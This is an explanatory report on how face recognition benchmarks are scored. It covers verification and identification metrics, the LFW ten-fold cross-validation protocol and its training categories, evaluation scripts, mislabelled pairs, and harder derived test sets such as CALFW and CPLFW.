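# How Face Recognition Benchmarks Are Scored: LFW Verification, Large-Gallery Identification and Top-K Accuracy

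## Scores, thresholds and the tasks being tested

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of face images to check or discover who someone is. People use it to unlock phones, airports to check travellers against their documents, and police forces to search collections of mugshots. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) dates the first fully automated system to 1973. For decades afterwards, engineers hand-designed the facial features that systems compared. Since the 2010s, neural networks have learned those features from labelled photographs. By 2018, the best error rates were about a hundredth of their 2010 level, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

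A benchmark is a set of test images together with rules for turning a system's output into a number. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the best known, tests whether a system can tell if two photographs show the same person. MegaFace tests whether it can find the right face among up to a million others. Both produce percentages, but these are not directly comparable, since the same software can score above 99% under one set of rules and far lower under another. This can happen because the software usually outputs a score for a pair of images, rather than a name or a yes or no, and each benchmark has its own rules for turning those scores into a result.

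### From photograph to score

A typical system first detects the face, then shifts, rotates and scales the picture so that the eyes, nose and mouth land in standard positions, and crops it to a small square. A neural network converts the crop into a list of numbers called an embedding. *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Brazilian politicians in public videos, uses a common current set-up that converts a crop of 112 × 112 pixels into 512 numbers. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes an earlier Google system that used 128 numbers.

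The list as a whole works as a position, and no single number in it stands for a feature such as the width of a nose or the colour of an eye. Training arranges these positions. Schroff and his co-authors showed their network three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else, and adjusted it until the two matching photographs lay closer together than the mismatched ones by a set margin. Most newer systems train with a different objective but have the same aim. The trained network can place people who never appeared in its training data, so an operator can enrol a new person by storing an embedding, without retraining the network. The stored representation is called a template, and it may combine several images of the person.

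Comparing two faces then means comparing two vectors. Systems commonly rescale every embedding to length 1, which puts all faces on the surface of a sphere. For two such vectors a and b, the cosine similarity is their dot product:

cos(a, b) = a · b

It runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). FaceNet used squared distance instead, where a small value means a likely match. For vectors of length 1 the two measures carry the same information, because

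‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2(a · b)

In a toy embedding of only two numbers, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.96 and a squared distance of 2 − 1.92 = 0.08. *ScoreShield* (2026) points out that the two measures rank any set of pairs in the same order, so choosing between them doesn't change any benchmark result as long as the threshold is converted too. In one illustration, Schroff and his co-authors separated all the pairs they displayed with a squared-distance threshold of 1.1, which is equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.45. From here on, "similarity score" means any such number, with higher values meaning more alike.

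### Thresholds and the two error rates

A threshold turns the score into a decision. If the score reaches the threshold, the system declares a match; otherwise it declares a non-match. A score exactly equal to the threshold counts as a match in the formulas of Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, NIST's running test of one-to-one comparison. (NIST has since renamed its recognition tests FRTE, as its page on NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* explains, but the older reports keep the old initials.)

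Testing the decisions takes pairs whose true answer is known. A mated pair is two images of the same person, and a non-mated pair is two images of different people. Much of the literature writes "genuine" and "impostor" pairs, though nobody in an impostor pair need be pretending to be anyone. At a threshold t the two basic rates are:

TAR(t) = (mated pairs scoring t or higher) / (all mated pairs)

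FAR(t) = (non-mated pairs scoring t or higher) / (all non-mated pairs)

TAR is the true accept rate and FAR is the false accept rate. These definitions are adapted from FaceNet, with similarities in place of distances. Schroff and his co-authors call TAR the "validation rate", or VAL. NIST reports two error rates, the false match rate (FMR), which is FAR for single comparisons, and the false non-match rate (FNMR), which is 1 − TAR.

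TAR and FAR have separate denominators, so adding a million non-mated pairs of the same kind to a test leaves TAR unchanged and changes FAR only by sampling noise. The plain percentage of correct answers, however, shifts with the mix of mated and non-mated pairs.

When the software finds no face in a photograph, Grother and colleagues give every comparison involving that photograph a low score. These failures therefore raise FNMR and slightly lower FMR.

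### The example system

This report uses an invented system, not modeled on any particular product, to illustrate the arithmetic. Its scores for non-mated pairs follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for mated pairs follow one with mean 6 and standard deviation 1. All scores are independent of one another. Later sections apply each benchmark's rules to this system, so any difference between its results comes from the rules alone.

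With the threshold at 3, a non-mated pair causes a false accept when its score is at least three standard deviations above its mean. The probability of this is 0.00135, so FAR is 0.135%. A mated pair is falsely rejected when its score is more than three standard deviations below its mean of 6. By symmetry, this probability is also 0.00135, so TAR is 99.865%. In 100,000 comparisons of each kind, the expected totals are about 135 false accepts and 135 false rejections.

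Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

| Threshold | FAR | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.275% | 99.997% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 99.865% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 97.725% |

Plotting TAR against FAR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Choosing a threshold sets how strict the system is and selects one point on the curve. A system that does no better than chance would lie on the diagonal, where TAR equals FAR. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, observes that a model with no information about identity can reach a low false match rate only by rejecting nearly every pair, including mated ones.

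Two common metrics each summarize the curve in one number. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejections are equally frequent (FAR = 1 − TAR). For the example system, that threshold is 3 and the equal error rate is 0.135%. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly drawn mated pair scores higher than a randomly drawn non-mated pair. It is 0.5 for guessing and about 0.99999 for the example system. Neither metric measures performance specifically at strict thresholds, such as 4, where the example system rejects more than 2% of its mated pairs.

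The example system's gap of six standard deviations is a bit larger than the gap measured for a real network, but not unrealistically so. In *Mitigating Domain Mismatch in Face Recognition Using Style Matching*, Lin and Wu (2021) measured cosine scores for a small network on IJB-A, a collection of difficult photographs and video frames. Same-person scores averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.13, and different-person scores averaged 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.12, a gap of roughly five standard deviations. A cosine can't exceed 1, but the two systems can still be compared because shifting and rescaling all the scores, and the threshold with them, changes no decision.

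Assuming a bell shape gives the higher estimate of accuracy. If Lin and Wu's scores followed normal curves with those averages and spreads, the TAR would be about 99.7% at a FAR of 1%, but they measured 90.54%. The comparison is rough because their test compares templates built from several images, while the averages may describe single images. Still, the large shortfall suggests that there were far more very low mated scores, or very high non-mated scores, than normal curves would produce.

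Independence between pairs is also an idealisation. Grother and colleagues caution that real tests reuse images, and one blurred photograph that appears in a hundred pairs will tend to spoil all of them.

### Verification, closed-set and open-set identification

Verification is the one-to-one task, as in unlocking a phone. A person claims an identity, and the system compares a new image with the template for that identity, then checks the single resulting score against a threshold.

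Identification searches a gallery of enrolled images or templates for the person shown in another image, called the probe. With N gallery entries, a straightforward system computes N scores and sorts them. In the example system, if the person has one gallery entry, one score comes from the curve centred on 6 and the other N − 1 come from the curve centred on 0.

In closed-set identification, every probe is known to have a match in the gallery. Scoring needs no threshold because it measures only how high the correct match ranks. Top-K accuracy is the share of probes whose true match is among the K highest-scoring entries. Few real uses fit the closed-set assumption. NIST gives the example of a cruise ship on which every passenger is enrolled, so each face at the gangway should belong to someone in the gallery.

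In open-set identification, the person being searched for may not be enrolled in the gallery. A licensing office that checks whether an applicant already holds a driving licence under another name expects most searches to find nobody, so the system again needs a threshold that lets it return no match. Errors are counted per search. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is how often a search for an unenrolled person returns somebody, and the false negative identification rate (FNIR) is how often a search for an enrolled person misses them.

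NIST describes real applications as "almost always" open-set and complains that too many academic benchmarks run only closed-set searches. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) connects false arrests with police searches in which the person sought was not in the gallery, so the top-ranked candidate was bound to be someone else. Investigators often set the threshold to zero and review a list of fixed length, which comes back full whether or not it includes the right person.

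Lin and Wu's results show how much one network's scores can differ across the three tasks. On IJB-C, a larger relative of IJB-A with 3,531 people, their baseline network accepted 94.59% of mated pairs at a FAR of 1%. It put the right person first in 88.93% of closed-set searches. In the open-set test, with the threshold set so that 1% of searches for unenrolled people returned a false candidate, it found the right person in only 58.86% of searches for enrolled people. The open-set limit of 1% is stricter than the FAR of 1% because it applies to a whole search, which compares the probe with well over a thousand people, rather than to a single comparison.

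### What a protocol fixes

A score depends on the benchmark's protocol as well as the task. The protocol fixes which pairs or searches count, what training data developers may use, how the threshold is set, and which number is reported.

The choice of pairs can largely determine a result. In NIST's verification test, the non-mated mugshot pairs are of people of the same sex, while the non-mated visa pairs are formed without regard to sex or age. Same-sex strangers tend to look more alike, so the mugshot pairs are harder to reject. In a more extreme case, Diano and colleagues report an AUC of 1.000 for their easy video frames and 0.440, worse than guessing, for their hard ones. But they sorted the frames by cosine similarity to the same politician's official portrait, and classed those scoring 0.30 or less as hard. Because the hard frames were selected for their low mated scores, the result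 is little guide to how often such frames occur or how another network would perform on them.

Rules on training data are mainly meant to prevent a network from being tested on people it was trained on. Many training sets and test sets are both drawn from photographs on the public web, and Kim and colleagues warn that the same people must not appear in both. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) fits a mapping from one network's embeddings to another's using 70% of the people in a dataset, then tests identification on the other 30%. NIST instead lets developers train on any data they like and keeps most of its test images private.

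Tests differ in the data they use to set thresholds. NIST's verification test uses its own non-mated scores. For a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, it takes the score that only 1 in 10,000 non-mated pairs reach, so the error rate matches its target by construction. *Damnatio Memoriae* (2026), a study of making networks forget chosen people, sets its thresholds on the non-mated pairs of a separate development set and then applies them to the test. This is closer to installing a real system, where someone must choose the threshold before the system is used, but the false accept rate in the test may miss its target. LFW tunes the threshold on one part of its pairs and scores another.

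Schroff and colleagues used two protocols with different measures in the same paper. They computed VAL and FAR on roughly a million held-out images of people absent from the training set, using grids of 100,000 by 100,000 images. On LFW, they followed the rules that permit labelled outside training data and reported a mean classification accuracy of 99.63%, a record at the time.

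## The LFW protocol: ten folds and a cross-validated threshold

The 99.63% that Schroff and colleagues reported on LFW is an average of ten scores. Each score comes from a different set of 600 pairs, with a threshold chosen using the other nine sets. The procedure dates from *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, 2007), the technical report that introduced the dataset. The dataset's designers expected researchers to train ten classifiers on LFW images. Researchers now usually train a network on other photographs and use LFW's training pairs only to set the threshold.

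### Building the dataset

LFW began as news photographs that researchers at Berkeley had gathered, with their captions, for a project called Faces in the Wild. *Cross-Age LFW* (Zheng, Deng and Hu, 2017) dates the photographs to Yahoo News in 2002 and 2003. Other groups soon wanted them for their own experiments, but more than 10% of the names were wrong and many photographs appeared more than once. So the LFW team relabelled them by hand, as Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues recount in a later survey, also titled *Labeled Faces in the Wild*.

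Huang and colleagues ran the Viola-Jones face detector on each photograph and removed the false detections. They dropped anyone they could not name from the caption or general knowledge. They also removed duplicates, which they defined as images from the same original photograph, even if cropped or compressed differently. Finally, they enlarged the detector's box around each face by a factor of 2.2 in each dimension and rescaled the result to 250 × 250 pixels.

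This left 13,233 images of 5,749 people. Mated pairs can come only from the 1,680 people with two or more images. The other 4,069 have one image each, so they can appear only in non-mated pairs.

LFW contains only faces that a 2007-era detector, Viola-Jones, could find. The detector works best on faces seen from the front, so the dataset has few side views and few faces seen from above or below. It also has few very dark images, because news photographs are rarely very dark. Huang and colleagues acknowledged both biases. They used the detector deliberately, so that a recognition method that worked on its output could be combined with the same detector in a complete system. As a result, LFW barely tests what happens when a system can't find a face.

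Neither person in a test pair may appear in the training data. Huang and colleagues also require a separate decision for each pair, as if those two images were the only ones in the test. For example, a system may not rule out a match because it has already matched one of the images to someone else.

### View 1 and View 2

The dataset comes with two arrangements of its images, called views. View 1 is for development, so researchers can try as many designs and settings on it as they like. Its training set has 1,100 mated and 1,100 non-mated pairs, its test set has 500 of each, and no person appears in both sets.

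Researchers use View 2 to produce the score they publish. Ideally they run it only once, because reporting the best of several attempts biases the score upward. Huang and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of ten subsets, or folds, so no person appears in more than one. They then drew 300 mated and 300 non-mated pairs within each fold, for a total of 6,000 pairs.

For a mated pair, they picked a person at random from those with at least two images, then two of that person's images. For a non-mated pair, they picked two people at random and one image of each. If a draw repeated an earlier pair, they drew again. Because the people were picked at random, many non-mated pairs show people of different sex or age, which makes those pairs easier to reject. This weakness is discussed in the next section.

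People with many images supply more mated pairs than others, even though everyone has the same chance at each draw. An average fold has only about 168 people with two or more images, and they have to supply 300 mated pairs. Someone with exactly two images can supply only one pair, so the remaining pairs must come from people with three or more.

The two views share images, which Huang and colleagues accepted in order to keep both views large. They described how someone could exploit this with a classifier that stored View 1's training images and found many of them again in View 2. They did not expect this to happen by accident, because memorising faces does not help on View 1's test set, where all the people are new. They also published the test pairs with the answers. They conceded that secret test data would have been a better safeguard, but they chose openness for practical reasons and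 relied on clear rules.

### Ten rounds of training and testing

After settling on a design with View 1, a researcher runs View 2 as follows:

1. Set aside fold 1 and combine the other nine into a training set of 2,700 mated and 2,700 non-mated pairs.
2. Train the classifier on those nine folds and fix all its settings, including the threshold.
3. Classify the 600 pairs of fold 1 and record the percentage that are right.
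4. Start afresh with fold 2 set aside, and continue until each fold has been the test fold once.

This is ten-fold cross-validation, and it produces ten classifiers, each with its own score. The rounds have to stay independent. A researcher may not pick the setting that works best across all ten training sets, because each round's test pairs are training pairs in the other nine.

A pair that the system fails to process counts as wrong. Learned-Miller and colleagues apply this rule to a system that Kumar and colleagues published in 2009. The system had failed to process 53 of the 6,000 pairs, and its developers had counted about 85% of those as correct. The correction lowered its accuracy from 85.29% to 84.52%.

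With pᵢ for the percentage correct on fold i, Huang and colleagues ask for at least two numbers. One is the estimated mean accuracy:

μ̂ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) / 10

The other is the standard error of that mean, which depends on σ̂, the estimated standard deviation of the ten scores:

σ̂ = √[ Σ(pᵢ − μ̂)² / 9 ]

SE = σ̂ / √10

All folds are the same size, so the mean accuracy equals the share of correct answers among all 6,000 pairs. One pair accounts for 0.167 percentage points in its own fold and 0.017 points in the final score. An accuracy of 99.63% means 22 wrong answers.

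The standard error estimates how much the mean would vary if someone repeated the experiment on fresh data of the same kind. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be somewhat too small, because any two of the ten training sets share eight folds, which makes the ten classifiers more alike than if they had been trained on separate data. They still thought it useful for comparing methods because the test folds don't overlap. They also caution that if the standard errors of two methods overlap, the difference between the methods is not statistically significant at the 5% level, but a lack of overlap doesn't prove that the difference is significant.

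### Choosing the threshold on nine folds

If a system already produces a similarity score, only the threshold still needs fitting. The table below gives invented error counts for one round at three candidate thresholds. Each sum is false accepts plus false rejections.

| Threshold | Errors on the nine training folds (5,400 pairs) | Errors on the tenth fold (600 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 33 + 15 = 48 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
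| 0.40 | 16 + 20 = 36 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 0.45 | 7 + 38 = 45 | 0 + 6 = 6 |

A threshold of 0.40 gives the fewest errors on the nine training folds, so it is the one used for this round. It makes five errors on the tenth fold, for a score of 595/600, or 99.17%. A researcher who looked at the tenth fold first would pick 0.35 and report 597/600, or 99.50%.

The system is the same in both cases. The lower threshold is more accurate on the tenth fold because three mated pairs there happened to score between 0.35 and 0.40. On new pairs, a threshold of 0.35 would probably be less accurate than 0.40, as it was on the other 5,400 pairs.

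This error does not average out over the ten folds. The threshold chosen on the other nine folds is always among the candidates, so choosing on the test fold can raise a fold's score or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. A third of a percentage point is about twice the improvement FaceNet made when it raised the best published result from 99.47% to 99.63%. Huang and colleagues explicitly rule out choosing the threshold on the test data, including by drawing a performance curve on that data and reporting its most accurate point.

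The example system from the previous section can now get an LFW score. Because half of the pairs are mated, accuracy at a threshold t is the plain average of the two success rates:

accuracy(t) = [TAR(t) + 1 − FAR(t)] / 2

Accuracy is highest at a threshold of 3, where both error rates are 0.135%. The system's expected LFW accuracy is therefore 99.865%, or about eight errors in 6,000 pairs. A threshold fitted on nine folds will differ slightly from 3, but accuracy is still 99.858% at 2.9 or 3.1.

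Choosing the threshold on each test fold inflates the score more. With the threshold fixed at 3, about 44% of folds would contain no errors. But in about 70% of folds, some threshold classifies all 600 pairs correctly, and a researcher who tuned on the test fold would find it. The reported average would rise above 99.9%, although the system's true accuracy can't exceed 99.865% at any threshold.

The accuracy formula weights false accepts and false rejections equally. The protocol sets no limit on the false accept rate (FAR) in advance, so the FAR is whatever results from using the most accurate threshold.

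### Which training data count

The 2007 rules distinguished between using the nine training folds with and without the names of the people pictured. If one training pair consists of the 10th and 12th images of George W. Bush, and another of the 42nd and 50th, a researcher who uses the names knows that all four show Bush and can form four more mated pairs: 10 with 42, 10 with 50, 12 with 42 and 12 with 50.

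In unrestricted training, researchers can use the names to form as many training pairs as they want. In image-restricted training, they discard the names and keep only the "same" or "different" label of each listed pair. They may still infer a new pair when two listed pairs share an image. For example, if images 1 and 2 match, and images 2 and 3 match, then images 1 and 3 also match. Huang and colleagues did not want to forbid the extra pairs or penalise people who preferred not to add thousands of them, so they asked researchers to state which method they had used. The test pairs are the same for both methods.

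Both options assumed that people would train on LFW alone, and many soon stopped doing so. Some used alignment software that other people had trained on other faces. Some studied large collections of unlabelled faces to design better image features, and some added labelled pairs from elsewhere. The curators first split the image-restricted results into those with and without outside data, and then separated the methods that used it only for alignment. Eventually Huang and Learned-Miller (2014) replaced the whole scheme in a second technical report titled *Labeled Faces in the Wild*. It defines six categories:

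| Category | Labels allowed from LFW's training folds | Data allowed from outside LFW |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | No identities or pair labels | Images and annotations without identities |
| Image-restricted, no outside data | Labels of the listed pairs | None |
| Unrestricted, no outside data | Pair labels and names | None |
| Image-restricted, label-free outside data | Labels of the listed pairs | Images and annotations without identities |
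| Unrestricted, label-free outside data | Pair labels and names | Images and annotations without identities |
| Unrestricted, labeled outside data | Pair labels and names | Any of these, plus identities and pair labels |

There is no seventh combination, image-restricted with labelled outside data, because someone with unlimited labelled pairs from elsewhere gains little from the names in LFW. Withholding those names would therefore no longer separate one method from another.

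Huang and Learned-Miller exclude even unlabelled videos of faces from the label-free categories, because software can follow a face from frame to frame and so produce mated pairs without anyone naming the person. In every category, they bar images of people in the test fold from training and forbid manual alignment of test images. When a paper doesn't make its training data clear, they may ask its authors, leave the result off the LFW website or list it in the most permissive category.

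Results in the survey by Learned-Miller and colleagues give some idea of how much the categories matter. A 2013 method by Chen and colleagues reached 93.18% with label-free outside data and 95.17% after training on 99,773 labelled images of 2,995 people. The first system to pass 90%, in 2011, was also one of the first to use a large amount of labelled outside data.

Learned-Miller and colleagues also explain why the restricted categories still matter, even though scores there are lower. Many other recognition problems lack millions of labelled examples, so a method that learns from a few thousand pairs is useful for them too. And when everyone trains on the same data, a better score has to come from a better method. With private training sets, readers can't tell how much of an improvement comes from the method rather than the data.

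Researchers can also hold the network design fixed and compare training sets. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) collects published LFW scores for networks of one standard design, ResNet-50, most of them trained on roughly half a million images. The scores ranged from 84.07% for an early set of computer-generated faces to 99.50% for CASIA-WebFace, a set of real photographs. Training methods may have differed too, so the data may not explain the whole gap. Still, scores for the same network design varied by about 15 points, which makes it hard to treat an LFW score as a measure of the design alone.

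### Why the unsupervised category has no accuracy score

An unsupervised method might score each pair by the distance between the two images' colour histograms, which requires no training on matching faces. But calculating the percentage of correct answers also needs a threshold, and finding the best one takes labelled pairs.

Some researchers had called their methods unsupervised even though they had used labels to set the threshold. Huang and Learned-Miller reject this. They also reject setting the threshold at the median score so that half the training pairs are accepted. This uses no individual labels, but it relies on knowing that half the pairs are mated, which is also information about the answers.

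Huang and Learned-Miller therefore ask for the AUC, which needs no single threshold. AUC and accuracy are not interchangeable, even though both can appear as percentages. If mated and non-mated scores follow normal curves of equal width, as in the example system, a system with an accuracy of 90% has an AUC of about 96.5%. An unsupervised result reported as AUC can therefore look much better than a supervised result reported as accuracy, even when the unsupervised system is no better.

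### A network trained elsewhere

FaceNet belongs to the most permissive category. Schroff and colleagues trained it on 100 to 200 million face images of about 8 million people, which is around ten thousand times as many images as LFW contains. In each round, they used the nine LFW training folds only to select a distance threshold. The threshold was 1.242 in nine of the ten rounds and 1.256 in the round that tested the eighth fold.

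Such close agreement is to be expected when 5,400 pairs determine a single number, the threshold. Huang and colleagues used cross-validation to keep a classifier with many adjustable parameters from being fitted to the test data. This protection matters much less when the network is already trained and only the threshold is left to fit.

The standard error has also changed meaning. The ten rounds once used ten separately trained classifiers, so differences in training contributed to the spread of their scores. Now all ten rounds use the same network, so the spread reflects differences between the folds' pairs and, very slightly, between thresholds. It doesn't measure how much the result would change if the network were retrained.

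The category also leaves image preparation largely open. FaceNet scored 98.87% (standard error 0.15) when Schroff and colleagues cropped the centre of each LFW image in a fixed way. It scored 99.63% (standard error 0.09) when they first ran their own face detector to align the faces better. The better alignment cut errors from about 68 to 22.

### The procedure in code

Many projects share evaluation code, so a few scripts determine how people apply the protocol. One example is *verification.py* (Sandberg, 2016), described here in a later version that borrows from InsightFace, an open-source face recognition project. The script takes precomputed embeddings for 6,000 pairs and computes the squared distance between the two embeddings in each pair. It then splits the list into ten consecutive blocks without shuffling. LFW's official file lists the pairs fold by fold, so the blocks match the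 official folds if the order is unchanged. A shuffled list would put the same people in training and test blocks, and the script would not detect it.

For each round, the script tries 400 thresholds, from 0 to 3.99 in steps of 0.01. This covers nearly the whole range, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 can't exceed 4. A step of 0.01 corresponds to 0.005 in cosine similarity. The script counts the correct decisions on the nine training blocks at each threshold and keeps the most accurate threshold. If several tie, it keeps the smallest, which is the strictest. It applies that threshold to the tenth block, then averages the accuracies from all ten rounds. The script can also fit a transformation of the embeddings on the training blocks, but this option is off by default, so only the threshold is fitted to LFW. The same grid appears in *insightface测试recognition验证集效果全过程*,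 a Chinese-language walk-through of InsightFace's own evaluation code.

Before any of this, the script adds two embeddings of each image and rescales the sum to length 1. It prints the resulting accuracy as "Accuracy-Flip", which indicates that the second embedding comes from a mirror image of the face. Averaging the two views smooths out some of the differences between the left and right sides of a photograph. Computing the second embedding doubles the network's computation, so a system in real use might skip it. The script never computes the accuracy without flipping.

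Mirroring the images may barely change LFW accuracy. The gluon-face *Model Zoo*, a page of results for a small network called MobileFaceNet, lists 99.55% without mirroring and 99.57% with it, or 27 and 26 misclassified pairs.

The number after the plus-or-minus sign needs care. Huang and colleagues asked for the standard error, and Schroff and colleagues reported it. Sandberg's script instead returns the standard deviation of the ten fold scores, and it divides by 10 where the 2007 formula divides by 9. If S is the sum of squared deviations from the mean, the two quantities are:

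script: √(S / 10)

standard error: √(S / 90)

With ten folds, the script's number is always exactly three times the standard error. The figures from gluon-face fit the script's formula. Its result without flipping is 99.55% ± 0.33, which would be ± 0.11 as a standard error. The ± 0.33 is almost four times FaceNet's ± 0.09, mostly because the two use different formulas.

The script also prints a batch number next to each result, which suggests that developers run it repeatedly to check a network during training. Huang and colleagues set View 1 aside for that purpose and wanted researchers to use View 2 as little as possible. If a developer tests twenty versions of a network on View 2 and publishes the best score, luck inflates that score, just as it does when the threshold is chosen on the test fold. Cross-validating the threshold doesn't remove this bias, because the choice between versions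 already used all ten folds.

### Other test sets with the same procedure

Several later test sets reuse LFW's procedure with harder pairs. The two photographs in a mated pair show the person at different ages in Cross-Age LFW (CALFW) and in different poses in Cross-Pose LFW (CPLFW). In AgeDB-30, the photographs in a mated pair are about 30 years apart. CFP-FP compares frontal views with profiles.

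Zheng and colleagues designed CALFW to follow the LFW protocol closely. They searched the web for new photographs of the people in LFW, kept each person in their original fold and formed 300 mated and 300 non-mated pairs per fold, so researchers can run CALFW without changing their LFW code.

*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice for all five sets. It places LFW, CALFW, CPLFW and AgeDB-30 in the category for labelled outside data, each with 3,000 mated and 3,000 non-mated pairs split into ten folds. CFP-FP works the same way with 3,500 of each. The researchers compute a best threshold in each fold, apply it, and report the mean accuracy with the standard deviation. They don't specify whether the threshold for a fold comes from the other nine, a detail the worked example above depended on.

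They also apply the procedure to twelve datasets of computer-generated faces, drawing 3,000 mated and 3,000 non-mated pairs at random from each. They take a balanced list of pairs and a rule for setting a threshold from LFW, and neither depends on LFW's photographs.

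## What a near-perfect LFW score leaves out

Taigman and Wolf (2011) report in *Leveraging Billions of Faces to Overcome Performance Barriers in Unconstrained Face Recognition* that the first non-trivial result on LFW was 72%, or 1,680 errors in 6,000 pairs. Their own system, built at face.com, reached 91.3%, or about 520 errors. FaceNet made 22 errors in 2015. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, reproduced a score of 99.82%, or 11 errors, for a freely available network.

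At this level, the scores barely separate one network from another. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification*, tested 15 networks, combining five training methods with three training sets. The networks' LFW scores ranged from 99.73% to 99.82%, a difference of five pairs out of 6,000. That range is about as large as FaceNet's standard error of 0.09 percentage points.

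Researchers often compare these scores with a human figure of 97.53%, which comes from the team that built the 85.29% system described in the previous section. In 2009 the team paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the 6,000 pairs. Ten people judged each pair and rated their confidence, and the team averaged the ten ratings. The averaged answers were right 99.20% of the time with the original photographs, and 97.53% of the time with almost everything except the face blacked out. When the team instead hid the face and left the hair, body and background, people still got 94.27% right, which is better than face.com's system did two years later with the faces in view.

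The 97.53% is the fairer comparison for a network that also sees only a tight crop, but it isn't the accuracy of a typical person looking at strangers. Averaging ten opinions removes many individual mistakes. Learned-Miller and colleagues add that many people in LFW are celebrities, so the human judges had probably seen them before, an advantage that software isn't allowed under the rules.

### Wrong labels and the highest honest score

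Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels in LFW. The dataset has three photographs under the name Jim O'Brien, and View 2 pairs the first with each of the other two, labeling both pairs as the same person. Taigman and Wolf noticed that their system clearly separated the faces. The photographs show two different basketball coaches who share a name.

In their 2016 survey, Learned-Miller and colleagues counted five mislabeled pairs among the 6,000, which would limit a perfect system to 5,995 correct answers, or 99.92%. The dataset's home page, Labeled Faces in the Wild, listed one more in 2017 and another in 2018. It now lists seven, although its introductory text still gives six. With seven wrong labels, the ceiling is 5,993 out of 6,000, or 99.88%.

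All seven pairs are labelled as mated but show two different people. A wrong name is less likely to make a non-mated pair's label wrong, because the two faces nearly always belong to different people anyway. The curators have left the errors in place and ask researchers not to correct them, so that new scores remain comparable with old ones.

A system can exceed the ceiling only by giving the wrong answer on a mislabelled pair. Learned-Miller and colleagues say this could happen by luck, but they would suspect that the system had been fitted to the test data. They attribute five of FaceNet's 22 errors to wrong labels. One of the other 17 involves a photograph of Nicole Kidman wearing an artificial nose for a film role.

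The label errors now account for a large share of the errors LFW counts. If a network has 11 errors but judged all seven mislabelled pairs correctly, only four of those errors are real mistakes. The example system would make about eight errors on a perfectly labelled list but about 15 on the real one, where it would score 99.75%.

### Why randomly drawn pairs are easy

Sex alone distinguishes the two faces in many of LFW's randomly drawn non-mated pairs. If a quarter of the people in a dataset are women, 37.5% of randomly drawn pairs consist of a man and a woman (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). A program that recognised only sex, and declared a match whenever both faces were of the same sex, would get every mated pair and 37.5% of the non-mated pairs right. Its accuracy would be 68.75%, about three points below the first non-trivial LFW result.

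Age differences reveal more about whether a pair is mated, meaning that both images show the same person. Borsukiewicz and colleagues, in their 2026 work on computer-generated test sets, give the average age gap in LFW as 4.94 years for mated pairs and 14.85 years for non-mated pairs. A large difference in apparent age is therefore evidence that a pair is non-mated. Differences in ethnicity also help identify non-mated pairs.

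LFW's random pairs represent only a random impostor, according to the description of a variant called Fine-Grained LFW on the LFW home page. Someone deliberately trying to pass as another person would choose a person they resembled.

Mated pairs are easy for other reasons. The Viola-Jones detector left out most side views, and the photographs of each person were taken only a short time apart on average, so few people had changed much between them. As a result, a high LFW score mostly shows that a system can match fairly similar pictures of one person and tell apart people who look fairly different.

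### The same networks on harder pairs

CALFW and several other sets that reuse LFW's procedure have harder pairs. Zheng and colleagues matched CALFW's non-mated pairs on sex and race, which removes two of the easy clues. Age is hardly a clue either, since the average age gap is 16.61 years in mated pairs and 16.14 in non-mated ones. SLLFW, also called Fine-Grained LFW, replaces LFW's 3,000 random non-mated pairs with lookalikes picked by crowdworkers. XQLFW tests recognition when image quality is poor.

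Wu and colleagues ran their 15 networks on many of these sets and on three of their own: Hadrian, Eclipse and ND-Twins.

| Test set | What makes the pairs hard | Average accuracy of the 15 networks |
|---|---|---|
| LFW | Nothing in particular | 99.79% |
| CFP-FP | Frontal view against profile | 98.91% |
| AgeDB-30 | Age gap of about 30 years | 98.05% |
| SLLFW | Lookalikes | over 97% |
| CALFW | Age gap, same sex and race | 96.09% |
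| CPLFW | Head pose | 94.04% |
| Hadrian | Facial hair | 92.62% |
| XQLFW | Poor image quality | over 82.81% |
| Eclipse | Under- and overexposed faces | 82.81% |
| ND-Twins | Identical twins | 71.56% |

On average, the networks made about 13 errors on LFW, 235 on CALFW and 358 on CPLFW. Accuracy on the sets with harder pairs has improved too. In 2017, Zheng and colleagues found accuracy 10 to 17% lower on CALFW than on LFW, while the gap for these networks is under four points.

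A harder test set doesn't necessarily separate the networks better. All 15 scored lower on CALFW than on LFW, but their CALFW scores spanned only 0.21 points. On CPLFW their scores spanned about two points, from 92.92% to 94.98%. Some of CPLFW's difficulty may be spurious, however, because the copy that many researchers download includes images that don't show a face.

Hadrian and Eclipse show how much verification accuracy depends on the choice of pairs. Both consist of police mugshots with frontal poses, even lighting and plain backgrounds, which should be easier to match than news photographs. In Hadrian, the mated pairs show a man clean-shaven in one picture and fully bearded in the other, while the non-mated pairs show two different bearded men. In Eclipse, the mated pairs combine an unusually dark image of a face with an unusually bright one, while the non-mated pairs combine two dark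 images or two bright ones.

To check that mugshots weren't the problem, Wu and colleagues drew another 6,000 pairs from the same collection without regard to beards or exposure. All 15 networks scored between 99.78% and 99.85%. The same networks could score above 99.7% or below 85% on the same kind of photograph, depending on which pairs the researchers picked.

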